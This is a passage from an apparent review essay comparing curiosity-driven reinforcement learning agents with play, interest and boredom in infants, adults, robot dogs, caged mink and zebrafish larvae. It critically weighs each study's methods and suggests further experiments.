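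Despite this result, the agent may still have needed to learn to see. Its self-model had its own visual network, which kept training and could learn what an object looks like from the errors that followed.

Seeking prediction errors is also not enough to produce much play. The second agent sought them too, but had an object within reach in only 12.8% of frames. How much an agent appears to like objects therefore depends heavily on what its world model has to predict.

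Some of the main agent's play may also be a form of the noisy-TV problem. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard the agent presses, so the agent can't infer the force from what it sees. Haber and colleagues use this example to show that guessing actions can be impossible. An agent that seeks wrong guesses has a reason to keep pressing. The main agent clearly learned something from its pushes, but it still guessed the force wrong almost half the time. To distinguish play from fixation, an experimenter could record the direction of every push, or put an agent that seeks learning progress in the same room.

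### A robot dog on a play mat

A much older experiment used learning progress with a real robot. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, placed an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with several toys. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite. Its sensors could detect an object in view, something in its mouth, or something swinging in front of it. It had no built-in knowledge that biting works only on a toy, or that it could detect bashing a toy only while looking at it.

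The robot had to measure its progress separately for each activity. If its prediction error was 0.8 while it tried to bite and 0.1 while it looked around, comparing each error with the one before would make a switch from biting to looking register as progress of 0.7, although the robot had learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore had the program divide the robot's experience into regions as it went along, with a separate predictor for each. The robot usually chose the action whose region's error had recently fallen fastest, and otherwise acted at random.

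In the run described in detail, the robot began with random actions and then just looked around for a while. Next it bit in all directions and then bashed in all directions, mostly at nothing. After that it studied one of the toys by moving its head so that the toy went in and out of view. Then it repeatedly bit the toy that could be bitten, and finally bashed the toy that could be bashed.

Oudeyer and colleagues tracked the share of each activity in the robot's last 100 actions. Each activity's share rose to a peak and then fell while the toys stayed in place, whereas random action would produce flat curves. The curves therefore show disengagement much more directly than the playroom data do.

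Because a run with the real robot took most of a day, the researchers trained a computer model on several thousand of its actions and ran 200 simulated experiments. Every simulated robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and 78% went through a period of successful bashing. Only 34% followed the full sequence, in which looking came first and both biting and bashing were aimless before they were well aimed. The robot's body partly explains the usual order. Looking has two adjustable settings, biting three and bashing four, so the robot is likely to make progress sooner on the simpler activities.

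Oudeyer and colleagues did not compare the play-mat robot with one that sought errors, but they made that comparison in a simpler simulation. In it, a toy reacted to the pitch of sounds made by a wheeled robot. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it stop, and a third made it jump to the robot. The robot that sought learning progress first concentrated on making the toy jump to it, which was easy to predict. It then moved on to stopping the toy, where its distance from the toy depended on how it drove. It avoided the random movement throughout. The robot that sought errors spent its time in situations that taught it little about the stopped toy. Unlike the main agent in the playroom, the robot that sought learning progress avoided a toy's behavior when there was nothing to learn from it.

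### Tricks that come and go

*Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company DeepMind, followed two simulated robots through 100,000 episodes each. One was an arm with a three-fingered gripper, in a bin with a red cube and a blue cube. The other was a small humanoid with 20 joints. Both received a reward that grew with the prediction error of a world model, which predicted positions and speeds instead of pictures.

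The arm began by pushing both cubes around and soon started pushing them up the sloping walls of the bin, which made them easier to pick up. After about 15,000 episodes it favored the red cube and lifted it for long stretches. By 25,000 it could lift a cube without using the walls. From about 40,000 it carried cubes over long distances and out of its workspace, at 70,000 it balanced them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began to move both at once. Groth and colleagues suggest that the arm kept lifting the cubes because lifting added height to the things the world model had to predict. At 20 seconds per episode, the whole run lasted about 23 days of simulated time.

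The humanoid first learned to keep its balance and then to stumble back and forth. At around 40,000 episodes it stood on one foot, caught itself when falling backward, and discovered how to sit down. It later returned to walking, and after about 70,000 episodes it balanced again with variations such as bending its knee. Its balancing is weak evidence of curiosity, though, because an episode ended early if the robot was about to fall. As with death in video games, this gives an agent with positive rewards a separate reason to stay upright.

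In a summary for DeepMind's website, Groth and colleagues explain that these behaviors don't last because new ones overwrite them in the network. Once the reward for lifting the red cube has shrunk, training reinforces a different behavior, which replaces the lifting. This makes it hard for an observer to tell whether an arm that has stopped lifting cubes has lost interest, like a child who is tired of blocks but can still stack them, or has lost the skill.

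The researchers got around this by saving a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. When a new policy had to learn to lift the red cube for a reward, five copies from the middle or later part of the first 30,000 episodes helped it about as much as a set of hand-designed rewards, so the saved copies had kept useful skills. To test whether the arm itself had kept the skill of lifting, someone could take its policy after it had stopped lifting cubes, reward it for lifting, and see whether it learned faster than a new policy. Faster learning would suggest that the arm had lost interest but kept at least part of the skill.

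Each of the two timelines comes from a single run, and the researchers identified most of the behaviors by watching. They also scored the saved policies on reaching, lifting and walking, but had no scores for sitting down or balancing a cube on its corner. The description of the arm as "investigating" a cube's stability is a person's interpretation of its movements.

### Playing instead of following orders

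In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) used a simulated robot that resembled a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. In each episode, the robot received a command made up of a verb, a color and a shape, such as "push left green pole," and earned a reward for carrying it out. It also earned rewards for varied movement and for curiosity, measured as the information gained from each observation. The researchers trained it on 60 of the 180 possible commands and tested it on the others.

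After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with full curiosity carried out 85.1% of the commands they had not been trained on, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. Curiosity mainly sped up learning, since the robots without it reached 80.8% after twice as much training.

Tinker and colleagues write, in describing a video of the fully curious robots, that halfway through training the robot often shows "play-like behavior" and doesn't achieve its goal, but by the end it goes straight for the goal. They are commenting on examples rather than reporting a count, and the robots also received rewards. The behavior could also be incompetence, since a half-trained robot that pushes the wrong object may be trying to obey the command. Its predictions were still poor at that stage, and in one test of planning from memory it moved toward an object that wasn't there. A fairer comparison would match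 curious and incurious robots at the same success rate and count how often each handles objects unrelated to the command.

Mohamed and colleagues' agent achieved wide coverage in object-handling tasks, but this coverage is just as hard to interpret. It could equally be a by-product of play or the result of a methodical search.

### Does it count as play?

Pellis and Pellis observe that people are more likely to call an animal's self-rewarding behavior play if the animal resembles us. The same bias could affect judgments of machines. A robot dog biting a toy on a baby's mat looks more playful than a sphere that pushes a cone from 2 meters away. In 2005, the ethologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria for play that reduce the influence of such impressions. *Defining and Recognizing Play* (Burghardt, 2011) requires a behavior to meet all five, each in at least one respect. *Creating a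 common terminology for play behavior to increase cross-disciplinary research* (Miller, 2017) quotes them in full.

**The behavior is not fully functional.** At least part of it must do nothing for the animal's current survival. The reward-free agents meet this criterion too easily, because nothing they do helps them survive, not even bumping into a wall. Useful behavior can still be play, so pushing objects can count as play even if it trains the agent's world model. Weisfeld and Cronin Weisfeld (2016), in *Is Play an Emotion?*, give the example of girls who play with their younger siblings while looking after them.

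**It is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or done for its own sake.** A behavior needs only one of these qualities to meet the criterion. The DeepMind arm's cube lifting qualifies because it brings intrinsic reward, which makes it "rewarding" in the machine-learning sense. The arm's behavior cannot show whether it enjoys lifting. Many researchers consider enjoyment central to play. When Miller compared definitions from 16 experts, the most common feature, present in 11 of them, was that play is rewarding or pleasurable.

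**Play differs from the serious version of the same behavior.** It may be incomplete, exaggerated or awkward, for example, or appear unusually early in life. The reward-free agents don't meet this criterion because they have no serious version of their behavior. The robot dog's first bites were awkward and met only air, but its later bites at the toy were no more serious. Tinker and colleagues' robot makes serious pushes on command, which researchers could compare with its play-like pushes. However, it is rewarded for obeying, which makes it a poor example of pure curiosity.

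**It is repeated, but not in a rigid form.** The agents meet this criterion better than the others. The arm lifted cubes over thousands of episodes and varied where it took them. The humanoid returned to balancing with new movements. The playroom agent also kept going back to its object, but it chose each action from a random sample, so some of the variety in its pushes came from chance.

**Play begins in a "relaxed field."** The animal must be healthy, fed and free from stress and competing needs. Held and Špinka (2011) take this to mean that nothing immediately threatens its fitness. The playroom agent is never hungry or in danger, so either it always meets this criterion or the criterion doesn't apply to it. The criterion is informative for animals because the same animal can be relaxed at one time and stressed at another, and an observer can see whether it still plays. Miller notes that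 one researcher has questioned this criterion for human play, so the agents' unclear result here matters less than their failure on the third criterion.

Under Burghardt's rule, that failure alone means the reward-free agents' behavior doesn't count as play. "Play-like" fairly describes what the arm and the robot dog do, but "object exploration" is a safer term for the playroom agent's behavior.

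The criteria would be easier to apply in a different experiment. Suppose the arm ran on a battery and had to lift a particular weight to recharge it. The experimenter could then compare this serious form of lifting with the way the arm lifts cubes, and lifting cubes would clearly not recharge the battery. The experimenter could also let the charge run low and see whether the arm left the cubes alone. But the arm would need some reason to recharge, such as a reward for staying charged, so it would no longer be trained only on curiosity.

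## How interest and boredom show in people and animals

Burghardt's criteria let an observer judge play by more than how playful an animal looks. An observer needs a similar standard to decide whether an agent acts interested or bored, based on how interested and bored people and animals behave. Infants, rats and mink can't describe their feelings, so researchers who study them have much the same problem as someone watching a curious agent.

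### Infants and moderate surprise

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, tested 42 infants aged seven and eight months. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen with an eye tracker. On the screen, a patterned box opened and closed every two seconds, sometimes revealing a toy and sometimes nothing. How often the toy appeared varied across displays, from rarely to every time. A display ended when the infant looked away for one second.

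The researchers measured surprise with a simple model that counts what the infant has seen. If the toy has appeared n times in N openings, the model gives it a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 2) of appearing at the next opening. After ten appearances in ten openings, an eleventh appearance has a probability of 11/12 and a surprisal of 0.13 bits. An empty box has a probability of 1/12 and a surprisal of 3.6 bits.

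Infants were most likely to look away from events with very low or very high surprisal, and least likely to look away at around 1.25 bits, a probability of about 0.42. In the example, an infant would tend to look away when the toy appeared for the eleventh time and also when the box was unexpectedly empty. A prediction-error agent would get its highest reward from the empty box.

The effect was small: an event one standard deviation from the average surprisal, in either direction, made an infant about 5% more likely to look away, and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, 30 infants watched objects pop up from three boxes, and the figure rose to 43% in a model that took into account which object had come just before. Neither analysis allowed for differences between individual infants, which makes the first result fragile. The researchers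 also discarded the few trials in which an infant watched for the full 60 seconds, although these are the clearest cases of sustained interest.

Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants look away from very surprising events because such events may signal that there is nothing to learn. This explanation would fit a learning-progress reward, but the experiments did not measure whether the infants learned anything. The researchers acknowledge that infants might instead prefer events that arouse them moderately.

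Earlier research that Kidd and colleagues describe also found that infants who see a familiar object again may at first prefer it to a new one, then quickly tire of it and turn to the new one. The curiosity formulas don't predict this brief preference unless the agent's world model has partly forgotten the familiar object.

### Adults choosing what to learn

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked whether adults keep track of their own progress. They recruited people online to play a guessing game with four families of monsters, and analyzed data from 382 of them. In each round, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right.

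In the easiest family, one feature determined which food a monster liked. A monster with a big flame might like fries, and one with a small flame might like salad. The next family had an additional feature that made no difference. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features, and in the fourth it was random. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, players freely chose which family to play for 250 rounds. They earned $1 however well they did.

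Ten and colleagues told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible for a test at the end. These players spent 37% of their free rounds on the random family, more than on any other. The other 186 players, who had no goal beyond finishing the game, spent 33% of their free rounds on the easiest family and 23% on the random one, which is close to the 25% expected if they had no preference. On average, neither group avoided the random family, even though nobody could learn it.

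The researchers next tried to predict each player's choices by giving every family a value:

U = w₁ × (share of recent guesses correct) + w₂ × (recent change in that share)

The second term is learning progress. If a player's accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, progress is 0.3. For the random family, progress stays near zero. The weights w₁ and w₂ can differ between players. A player who likes difficult tasks has a negative w₁, and one who seeks progress has a positive w₂.

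The full formula predicted choices better than either term alone for 71% of the players who had been told to learn and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for the extra term. Progress therefore influenced many players' choices, but most players didn't necessarily seek it. The average weight on progress was only slightly above zero in both groups (0.06 and 0.08), and the weights varied so widely that many were probably negative.

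Of the players whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought difficulty. The difference may not be entirely due to strategy, since people who learn quickly also have more progress to follow.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) tested people in a situation closer to that of a reward-free agent. The 55 participants, who received university credit for taking part, played a game with three cartoon characters. They clicked on a character to make it hide behind a long hedge, then clicked to guess where it would reappear. They received no instructions on how to find the characters and no reward for a correct guess, and they could switch to another character at any time.

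One character hid at widely scattered places around a spot that seldom moved, another stayed close to a spot that moved often, and the third was in between. The researchers used a computer model of each player's learning to estimate progress, defined as the drop in prediction error from one guess to the next. When progress was one standard deviation higher, players were about 12% less likely to switch.

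Novelty did not reliably predict when players left a character, but it strongly predicted which one they chose next. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress. The influence of novelty faded during the game. People may therefore leave an activity because their learning has slowed, but choose the next one because it is new. An agent with a single curiosity reward has only one quantity to guide both decisions.

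The players' guesses about the most scattered character did not improve, and they liked this character least. People here seem to have disliked something they could not learn, whereas in the monster game they kept choosing it. The researchers excluded four participants who never switched characters, so the results describe only people who explore.

Not all the evidence supports a role for learning progress. Poli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adults chose among 64 games and rated their own progress. The ratings did not predict their later choices. Players tended to move from easier to harder games and to prefer games they had not tried. Poli and colleagues suggest that people may be poor at reporting their progress even if it affects what they do.

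Researchers also disagree about how to calculate progress. According to *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, the theory doesn't specify a single mechanism, so several calculations could qualify. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a formula Poli and colleagues promoted in a later review may work less well than one that counts the size of a change in error but not its direction. Under their version, a sudden rise in error also attracts the learner. When a character moves to a new hiding place, a player following their version would tend to stay and find out what had changed, whereas one following the other formula would tend to leave.

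### Retreating to the familiar

People sometimes turn away from what they know least without losing interest in it. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 194 adults explored a simulated room with four tables. Each table had two decks of cards in two colors. On every turn, a player chose between two of the tables and turned over a card from one of the decks. The goal was to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given color before a test that came at an unpredictable time. Each correct answer earned $0.25, so the players were not exploring purely out of curiosity.

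Players usually chose the table they were less certain about. But on about a fifth of turns, they were so uncertain about both tables that they chose the one they knew better. These choices gave them information more slowly but took less time to make, and they did not impair learning. According to the study, they were a way to save mental effort.

Players tended to choose the less familiar table again once they knew more overall, but someone who watched only the turns when they avoided it might think they found it boring or impossible to learn. A short period of avoidance is therefore poor evidence of boredom in a person, and an observer would need to see whether it lasts.

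### What boredom adds

Leaving an activity when learning slows is only a small part of human boredom. The failure to engage described in *The Unengaged Mind* can come from a dull environment or from an internal cause, as when someone is too distracted to follow an interesting film. An observer who saw this person give up on the film might wrongly conclude that it had stopped being interesting.

According to Westgate and Wilson's model of boredom (2018), people become bored when an activity is too easy or too hard to hold their attention, or when it serves no goal they value. A student may understand every step of an exercise and still find it boring because it seems pointless. A learning-progress reward has something like the first cause, but none of the curiosity formulas has an equivalent of the second, because an agent trained only on curiosity has no other goals for an activity to serve.

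Burn's *Bestial boredom*, a review of boredom in animals, emphasizes arousal, meaning how awake and alert an animal is. It describes boredom as an unpleasant state in which arousal is too low and the animal wants almost any change. Because the animal resists becoming drowsy, signs of sleepiness should alternate with restlessness. The review also cites a scale for human boredom with five components: disengagement, high arousal, low arousal, inattention, and a sense that time is dragging. A study of when agents leave things covers at most disengagement.

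Burn gives the example of Alex, an African grey parrot known for naming colors and counting objects. During training sessions, Alex would start to stare at the ceiling, give nonsensical answers, preen repeatedly, and ask to go back to the cage. Any one of these behaviors could have another cause, such as tiredness, so Burn recommends looking for several signs that together fit boredom better than other explanations.

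### Choosing something unpleasant

People may choose pain over having nothing to do. In *Just Think*, Wilson and colleagues (2014) let participants try a mild electric shock and asked whether they would pay to avoid another. Participants who said yes then spent 15 minutes alone in a room with only their thoughts and a button that delivered the shock. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed it at least once.

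The experiment had no comparison group with something absorbing to do, which weakens it as evidence that people would rather hurt themselves than be bored, though it is often taken that way. Most of the women never pressed the button, and some of the participants who did may have pressed it out of curiosity or simply because it was there.

Burn reports similar behavior in rats. Rats normally avoid bright light, but the longer they had been in darkness, the more often they pressed a lever that produced flashes of it. In another experiment, rats ate only their favorite food for three days. When they could choose again, they took a food they liked less, and even one they had learned to associate with sickness. The favorite food was just as nutritious, but had apparently lost its appeal through repetition.

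### Mink in bare cages

*Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink* (Meagher and Mason, 2012) includes the comparison that the shock experiment lacked. For about seven months, 16 mink lived in bare wire cages with a nest box. Another 13 had the same kind of cage plus a tunnel to a larger one with running water, shelves and objects to handle, including new ones every month.

An inactive animal in a bare cage could be bored, apathetic, or unable to feel pleasure (anhedonia). To tell these states apart, Meagher and Mason predicted how mink in each state would respond to something new. Apathetic mink would show little interest in anything, and mink with anhedonia would show little interest in rewards. Bored mink would be unusually interested in everything, including things they would normally avoid.

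The researchers presented ten stimuli for five minutes each. The unpleasant ones were a puff of air, the silhouette of an eagle, a glove used for handling the mink, and bobcat urine. The ones with no obvious meaning for a mink were a plastic bottle, a maraca, a peppermint scent, and a scented candle. The rewarding ones were a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase, and, for males, the feces of a female. They recorded how soon each mink touched the stimulus, how long it stayed in contact, and how long it faced it.

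Mink from bare cages touched all three types of stimuli sooner than the others. They also spent more time facing and touching the stimuli, although when Meagher and Mason analyzed each type separately, these differences were reliable only for the neutral stimuli. In a separate test, they ate more treats, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The pattern fits boredom much better than apathy or anhedonia.

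The mink were still selective, taking an average of 1.5 seconds to touch the toothbrush and 89 seconds to touch the glove. Bobcat urine produced few signs of fear, and the mink spent a long time in contact with it, so their interest in it is weak evidence that they accepted something unpleasant. The air puff and the glove frightened them more often, so contact with those is better evidence.

### Did the mink results hold up?

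Meagher, Campbell and Mason (2017), in *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates*, repeated the experiment with 20 males, including nine pairs of brothers with one brother in each kind of housing. Mink from bare cages again spent more time in contact with the stimuli, but they did not touch them sooner or eat more treats. Most of the males had just finished a mating season, which may have relieved their boredom and reduced the difference between the groups. The paper's abstract and results section give slightly different statistics for the unpleasant stimuli, and a correction followed in Meagher, Campbell and Mason (2018), *Corrigendum to ‘Effects of enrichment on boredom-like states in mink’*.

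A third experiment tested whether the heightened interest was a temporary state or a lasting effect of growing up in a bare cage. In *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced*, Polanco, Meagher and Mason (2021) kept 30 young male mink for seven months in cages with only a ball and a shelf. They then moved half of them to larger cages with more to do and retested all of them about six days later. The moved mink now spent less time in contact with the stimuli, but how soon they touched the stimuli and how many treats they ate did not change.

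The quick drop suggests that the interest was a temporary state. It does not show that the state was unpleasant, because mink with more to do may also spend less time on a plastic bottle. In the first two experiments, the researchers began a test only when the mink was in its ordinary cage, but an enriched mink may still have been able to leave for a more interesting place. A curious agent would also choose the more interesting place. Testing all the mink in identical bare enclosures, with no way back to their toys, would help distinguish boredom from a lack of other things to do.

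Researchers also looked for signs of boredom in undisturbed mink. In the first experiment, mink that spent more time lying awake tended to show more interest in the stimuli on some measures, while those that paced or made other repetitive movements tended to show less. In the second, the link with lying awake appeared again, mainly in enriched mink, but the link with repetitive movement did not. When Polanco and colleagues pooled all 79 mink from the three experiments, neither behavior was reliably associated with interest in the stimuli, so an observer could easily misjudge a mink's boredom from how much it paced or lay awake.

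Burn suggests that a severe, prolonged lack of stimulation may turn boredom into apathy. So an animal that ignores a new object could be content, or it could have been bored so long that it has stopped responding.

### Wanting one particular answer

Most of these experiments treat interest as a choice among places or activities. People can also be curious about one particular thing, such as who committed the murder in a detective novel. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), by Ady and colleagues, reviews research on animals and machines and identifies five properties of this kind of curiosity. The novel illustrates all of them:

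- **Directedness toward an inostensible referent.** The reader is looking for something she can describe but can't yet point to, the identity of the murderer, and keeps reading to find it.
- **Cessation when satisfied.** Her curiosity about the murderer ends when she learns the name.
- **Voluntary exposure.** She chose the book knowing that it would make her curious.
- **Transience.** If something else takes her attention, the curiosity can fade before she has the answer.
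- **Coherent long-term learning.** What she finds out connects with what she already knows and leads to further questions.

Prediction-error agents have little of this. They don't represent a question, so they never reach a point where they have the answer. They also receive their reward where the surprise occurs. Ady and colleagues consider it critical to separate the situation that makes someone curious from the one that satisfies the curiosity. For example, a reader may become curious on the first page and have to read to the last page to find the answer.

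They built a simple agent with the most immediate of these properties, then removed individual properties to see what each contributed. The complete agent went directly toward what would satisfy its curiosity and learned to seek out situations that would make it curious again. Removing a property substantially changed the agent's behavior. This shows that a program can be designed to have such properties, but not that they develop in agents trained on prediction error or novelty.

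### Testing agents for the same signs

A version of the mink experiments could be used to test reward-free agents, though no published study seems to have done this. One group of agents would train in an empty room and another in a room full of changing objects. Both groups would then enter the same new room with the same unfamiliar objects, and the experimenter would record how long they spent with each. Using the same room would prevent one group from having better alternatives, as the enriched mink did.

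Agents from the empty room might well show more interest for a reason unrelated to discomfort. Burda and colleagues divide their agents' reward by a running estimate of how much the return usually varies. Suppose a new object brings a raw reward of 0.5. If the estimate is 0.05 after training in the empty room and 0.5 after training in the full one, the scaled reward is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. The difference would shrink as the estimate adjusted. A second run with the same fixed divisor for both groups would show whether the scaling caused the extra interest.

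Testing whether agents accept something unpleasant would be harder, because a reward-free agent has no equivalent of an electric shock. The experimenter could add a fixed penalty for touching certain objects and see whether agents from the empty room accepted a larger penalty than other agents did, but the agents would then no longer be reward-free.

The table compares seven signs of interest and boredom in people and animals with the tests that researchers have made on reward-free agents.

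| Sign | People and animals | Tested in reward-free agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective approach | Infants watch moderately surprising events longest. Progress influences many adults' choices. | Yes. Kim and colleagues measured what agents looked at, and Haber and colleagues how often they had objects within reach. |
| Satiation | Players switch characters as learning slows. Rats tire of a favorite food. | Yes. The robot dog gave up activities it had practiced, and an agent that sought learning progress spent less time on spheres it could predict. |
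| Return after absence | Infants may briefly prefer a familiar object when they see it again. | No. The simulated humanoid went back to balancing, but nobody had taken the opportunity away. |
| Avoidance of the unlearnable | Mixed. Players disliked the most scattered character, but other players often chose the random monsters. | Yes. Some learning-progress agents turned away from random movement, while prediction-error agents stayed with it. |
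| Broad stimulus-seeking after deprivation | Mink from bare cages spend more time in contact with new stimuli. | Apparently not. |
| Restlessness | Bored people can be restless or lethargic. Pacing is not a reliable sign in mink. | Apparently not. |
| Acceptance of unpleasant stimulation | Some people shock themselves. Rats seek bright light after darkness. | No clear test. The agents that "danced" with skulls also received the game score, and nothing made the skulls unpleasant to them. |

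## Agents, people and animals tested on the same task

Most of the comparisons in that table pair studies that have little in common except the sign of interest or boredom. For example, an infant watches a box on a screen in one study, and an agent watches spheres in a simulated room in the other. A few researchers have instead put agents and people or animals in the same situation, or in versions similar enough to compare directly.

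### People in a random region

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave people a task similar to the maze with a television. Players saw one image at a time on a computer screen, with three gray disks below it. Clicking a disk brought up another image. There were 61 images, or states. Six formed a path to a goal, two were traps whose only exit led back to the start of the path, three were goals, and the other 50 made up a random region.

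At the fourth image on the path, one disk took the player to a random image in this region. From there, one disk always led back to the path, while the other two led to another random image among the 50. The first disk a player clicked at the fourth image always led into the random region, so everyone saw it at least once.

Players had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and what each looked like. But the chance of reaching two of the goals was about one in 100 million, so in practice each player found the same goal every time. The researchers assigned that goal's value at random. Of the 57 people whose data they analyzed, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. After finding a goal once, the 2-franc players had a good reason to look for a better one, unlike the 4-franc players, who had already found the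 best.

The 2-franc players searched longest before returning to the goal and spent the most time in the random region. Their searches did not get shorter between the second episode and the fifth, although the evidence for this is only moderate. The data were 3.7 times as likely if search length was unrelated to the episode as if it was related. Some of the 4-franc players also kept entering the random region, even though they had found the most valuable goal.

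The players were probably not lost. At the end, the researchers gave them some of the images on paper and asked them to draw the connections. Thirty of the 57 drew the whole path correctly. About a quarter drew the connection between the fourth image and one particular image from the random region. Half of these players had never made that move, so they had apparently understood how the region worked well enough to infer the connection.

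The researchers excluded four people who finished the experiment because they judged them inattentive: each took more than three times their group's average number of actions after the first episode. Three of the four had the 4-franc goal. Some of them may have been the keenest explorers, in which case the published results understate how much people explore when there is no more money to find.

### Which reward fits their choices

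Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared the players with four computer models. Three had one learning system for money and another for an intrinsic reward, and chose actions according to a weighted sum of the two. They differed only in the intrinsic reward, which was novelty, surprise or information gain. The novelty of a state s was −log p(s), where p(s) is how often s had come up so far relative to other states.

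The fourth model had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it started with optimistic expectations about money.

Suppose a player has seen 200 images, half of them in the random region and half spread evenly over the eight images of the path and the traps. Each of those eight has come up 12.5 times on average, so its novelty is about log₂(200/12.5), or 4 bits. Each random image has come up about twice, so its novelty is about log₂(200/2), or 6.6 bits. A player who seeks novelty still has a reason to go back to the random region. A player who seeks surprise does too, because a move to one of 50 equally likely images always brings log₂(50), or 5.6 bits, of surprise, while moves along the path become fully predictable. A player who seeks information gain should lose interest in the region after learning the odds of each image.

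The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the players and tested it on the rest. Novelty was the best explanation for most players, followed by information gain, and it was also the best explanation within each of the three groups. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices correctly in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance. Some of this increase may have little to do with novelty, since players who follow a learned route to the goal are easy to predict.

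This is the best evidence so far that people can respond to randomness much as a novelty-seeking agent does. But the players were looking for money, and the researchers note that exploration without a reward may have different causes. The 2-franc players also had some reason to think that a better goal was hidden in the random region, especially since they were not told whether the game involved chance. In the monster game described earlier, players with no learning goal showed no preference for the random family. One possible reason for the different results is that the random region offered 50 different pictures and the prospect of more money, though the two games also differ in many other ways.

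The novelty model also has 27 fitted parameters. According to the supplementary materials by Modirshanechi and colleagues, 12 of these set how strongly each of the three groups pursued money and novelty after the first episode. The model can therefore reproduce the 2-franc group's greater exploration without explaining it. The researchers describe their models as tools for summarizing data and do not claim that the novelty model reflects the true cognitive process. It was the best of the four models they compared, and one they did not test might do better.

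The researchers compare the players' behavior to endless scrolling on social media, where each swipe brings up something new. Scrolling is a better comparison than watching static, because the random region contained recognizable pictures and the players chose when to change them.

### Fish that stop swimming

*Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with zebrafish larvae in a situation where their actions have no effect. The animal data came from an earlier experiment by Mu and colleagues. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record activity throughout the brain. Mu and colleagues fixed each fish's head in place in front of moving stripes, which gave the fish the impression of drifting backward. A fish normally responds to such drift by swimming forward to hold its position.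 When swimming made no difference to what the fish saw, it struggled for a while, stopped, and later tried again.

Mu and colleagues traced this to two kinds of cells. Certain neurons signaled each failed attempt to swim, and astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, accumulated these signals. When the total reached a critical level, the astrocytes activated other neurons that suppressed swimming. When the researchers interfered with the astrocytes, the fish no longer gave up reliably.

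Keller and colleagues built a virtual fish from six linked segments with motors at the five joints. It first learned to swim freely toward a target and rest there, while a world model learned what swimming normally does. The researchers then froze this model, fixed the virtual fish's head in place and trained a new policy and a second world model. The agent's reward depends on the mismatch between the two models:

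ε = ‖old prediction − new prediction‖²

r = |ε̄ − ε|

where ε̄ is a running average of recent mismatches. While the agent is still, both models predict the same backward drift, so ε is small. When it swims, the old model predicts that the view will change as it did during free swimming, but the new one has learned that it won't.

Suppose the average is 0.1 and the agent starts to swim, which raises the mismatch to 0.9 and earns a reward of 0.8. If the agent keeps swimming, the average rises toward 0.9 and the reward fades. If it then stops, the mismatch falls back to 0.1 and the agent earns up to 0.8 again. The agent can therefore keep earning rewards by switching between swimming and resting.

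The agent learned to do this within 10 million training steps. Keller and colleagues also tested four established rewards: prediction error in inverse-dynamics features, RND, disagreement among three world models, and the version of learning progress that did best in Kim and colleagues' room. Agents with these rewards tried different behaviors for a while, but then either swam all the time or stopped altogether. Their swimming matched the real fish's significantly less well.

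This comparison favors the new reward, because Keller and colleagues designed it with the fish's behavior in mind. They took the absolute value in the formula to encourage regular switching, and the speed of the running average affects how often the agent switches. The older rewards were meant to make agents explore, and the head-fixed fish has almost nothing to explore. All the experiments included a penalty for effort, which could explain why some agents stopped moving once their curiosity reward had faded. The agent was not strictly reward-free, both because of this penalty and because the first world model came from training on a target.

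### How well the agent matches the fish's brain

Keller and colleagues also compared activity inside the agent's network with activity in the fish's brain, averaging both around the moments when swimming stopped or started. They matched each recorded neuron or astrocyte with the artificial unit whose activity correlated most strongly with it, and adjusted the correlation for noise in the recordings. They compared the brains of different fish to estimate how high a score could reasonably be, and these matched almost perfectly. The agent with the mismatch reward scored nearly as high. It scored much higher than agents with the other rewards, and higher than controls such as an untrained network and an agent trained only to save energy.

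A high score was easier to reach here than it might seem. If brain activity around a switch is so similar in every fish, much of it may consist of a few simple patterns, such as a sudden jump or a slow rise, and an artificial network with many units is likely to contain some that follow them. The controls make it less likely that any network would score as well, but the agent's reward already contains a signal of failed swimming and a running average that builds up over time. Keller and colleagues point out that these resemble what Mu and colleagues found in the neurons and astrocytes. The match is good evidence that a network trained this way develops fish-like signals, but weaker evidence that fish compute the same reward.

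The score doesn't measure whether the agent gives up at the same moment as a particular fish, because the researchers first found the switches in each record and then compared what happened around them. For behavior, they compared 20 seconds of a fish's swimming with 20 steps of the agent's.

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) extends this line of research to the voluntary actions of fruit flies.

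### Boredom, helplessness or neither

The fish in the experiment gives up swimming because its failures accumulate, not because it lacks anything new. Stopping after doing the same thing without result might look like boredom, but a bored animal should want something else to do, and the experiment does not show that the fish does.

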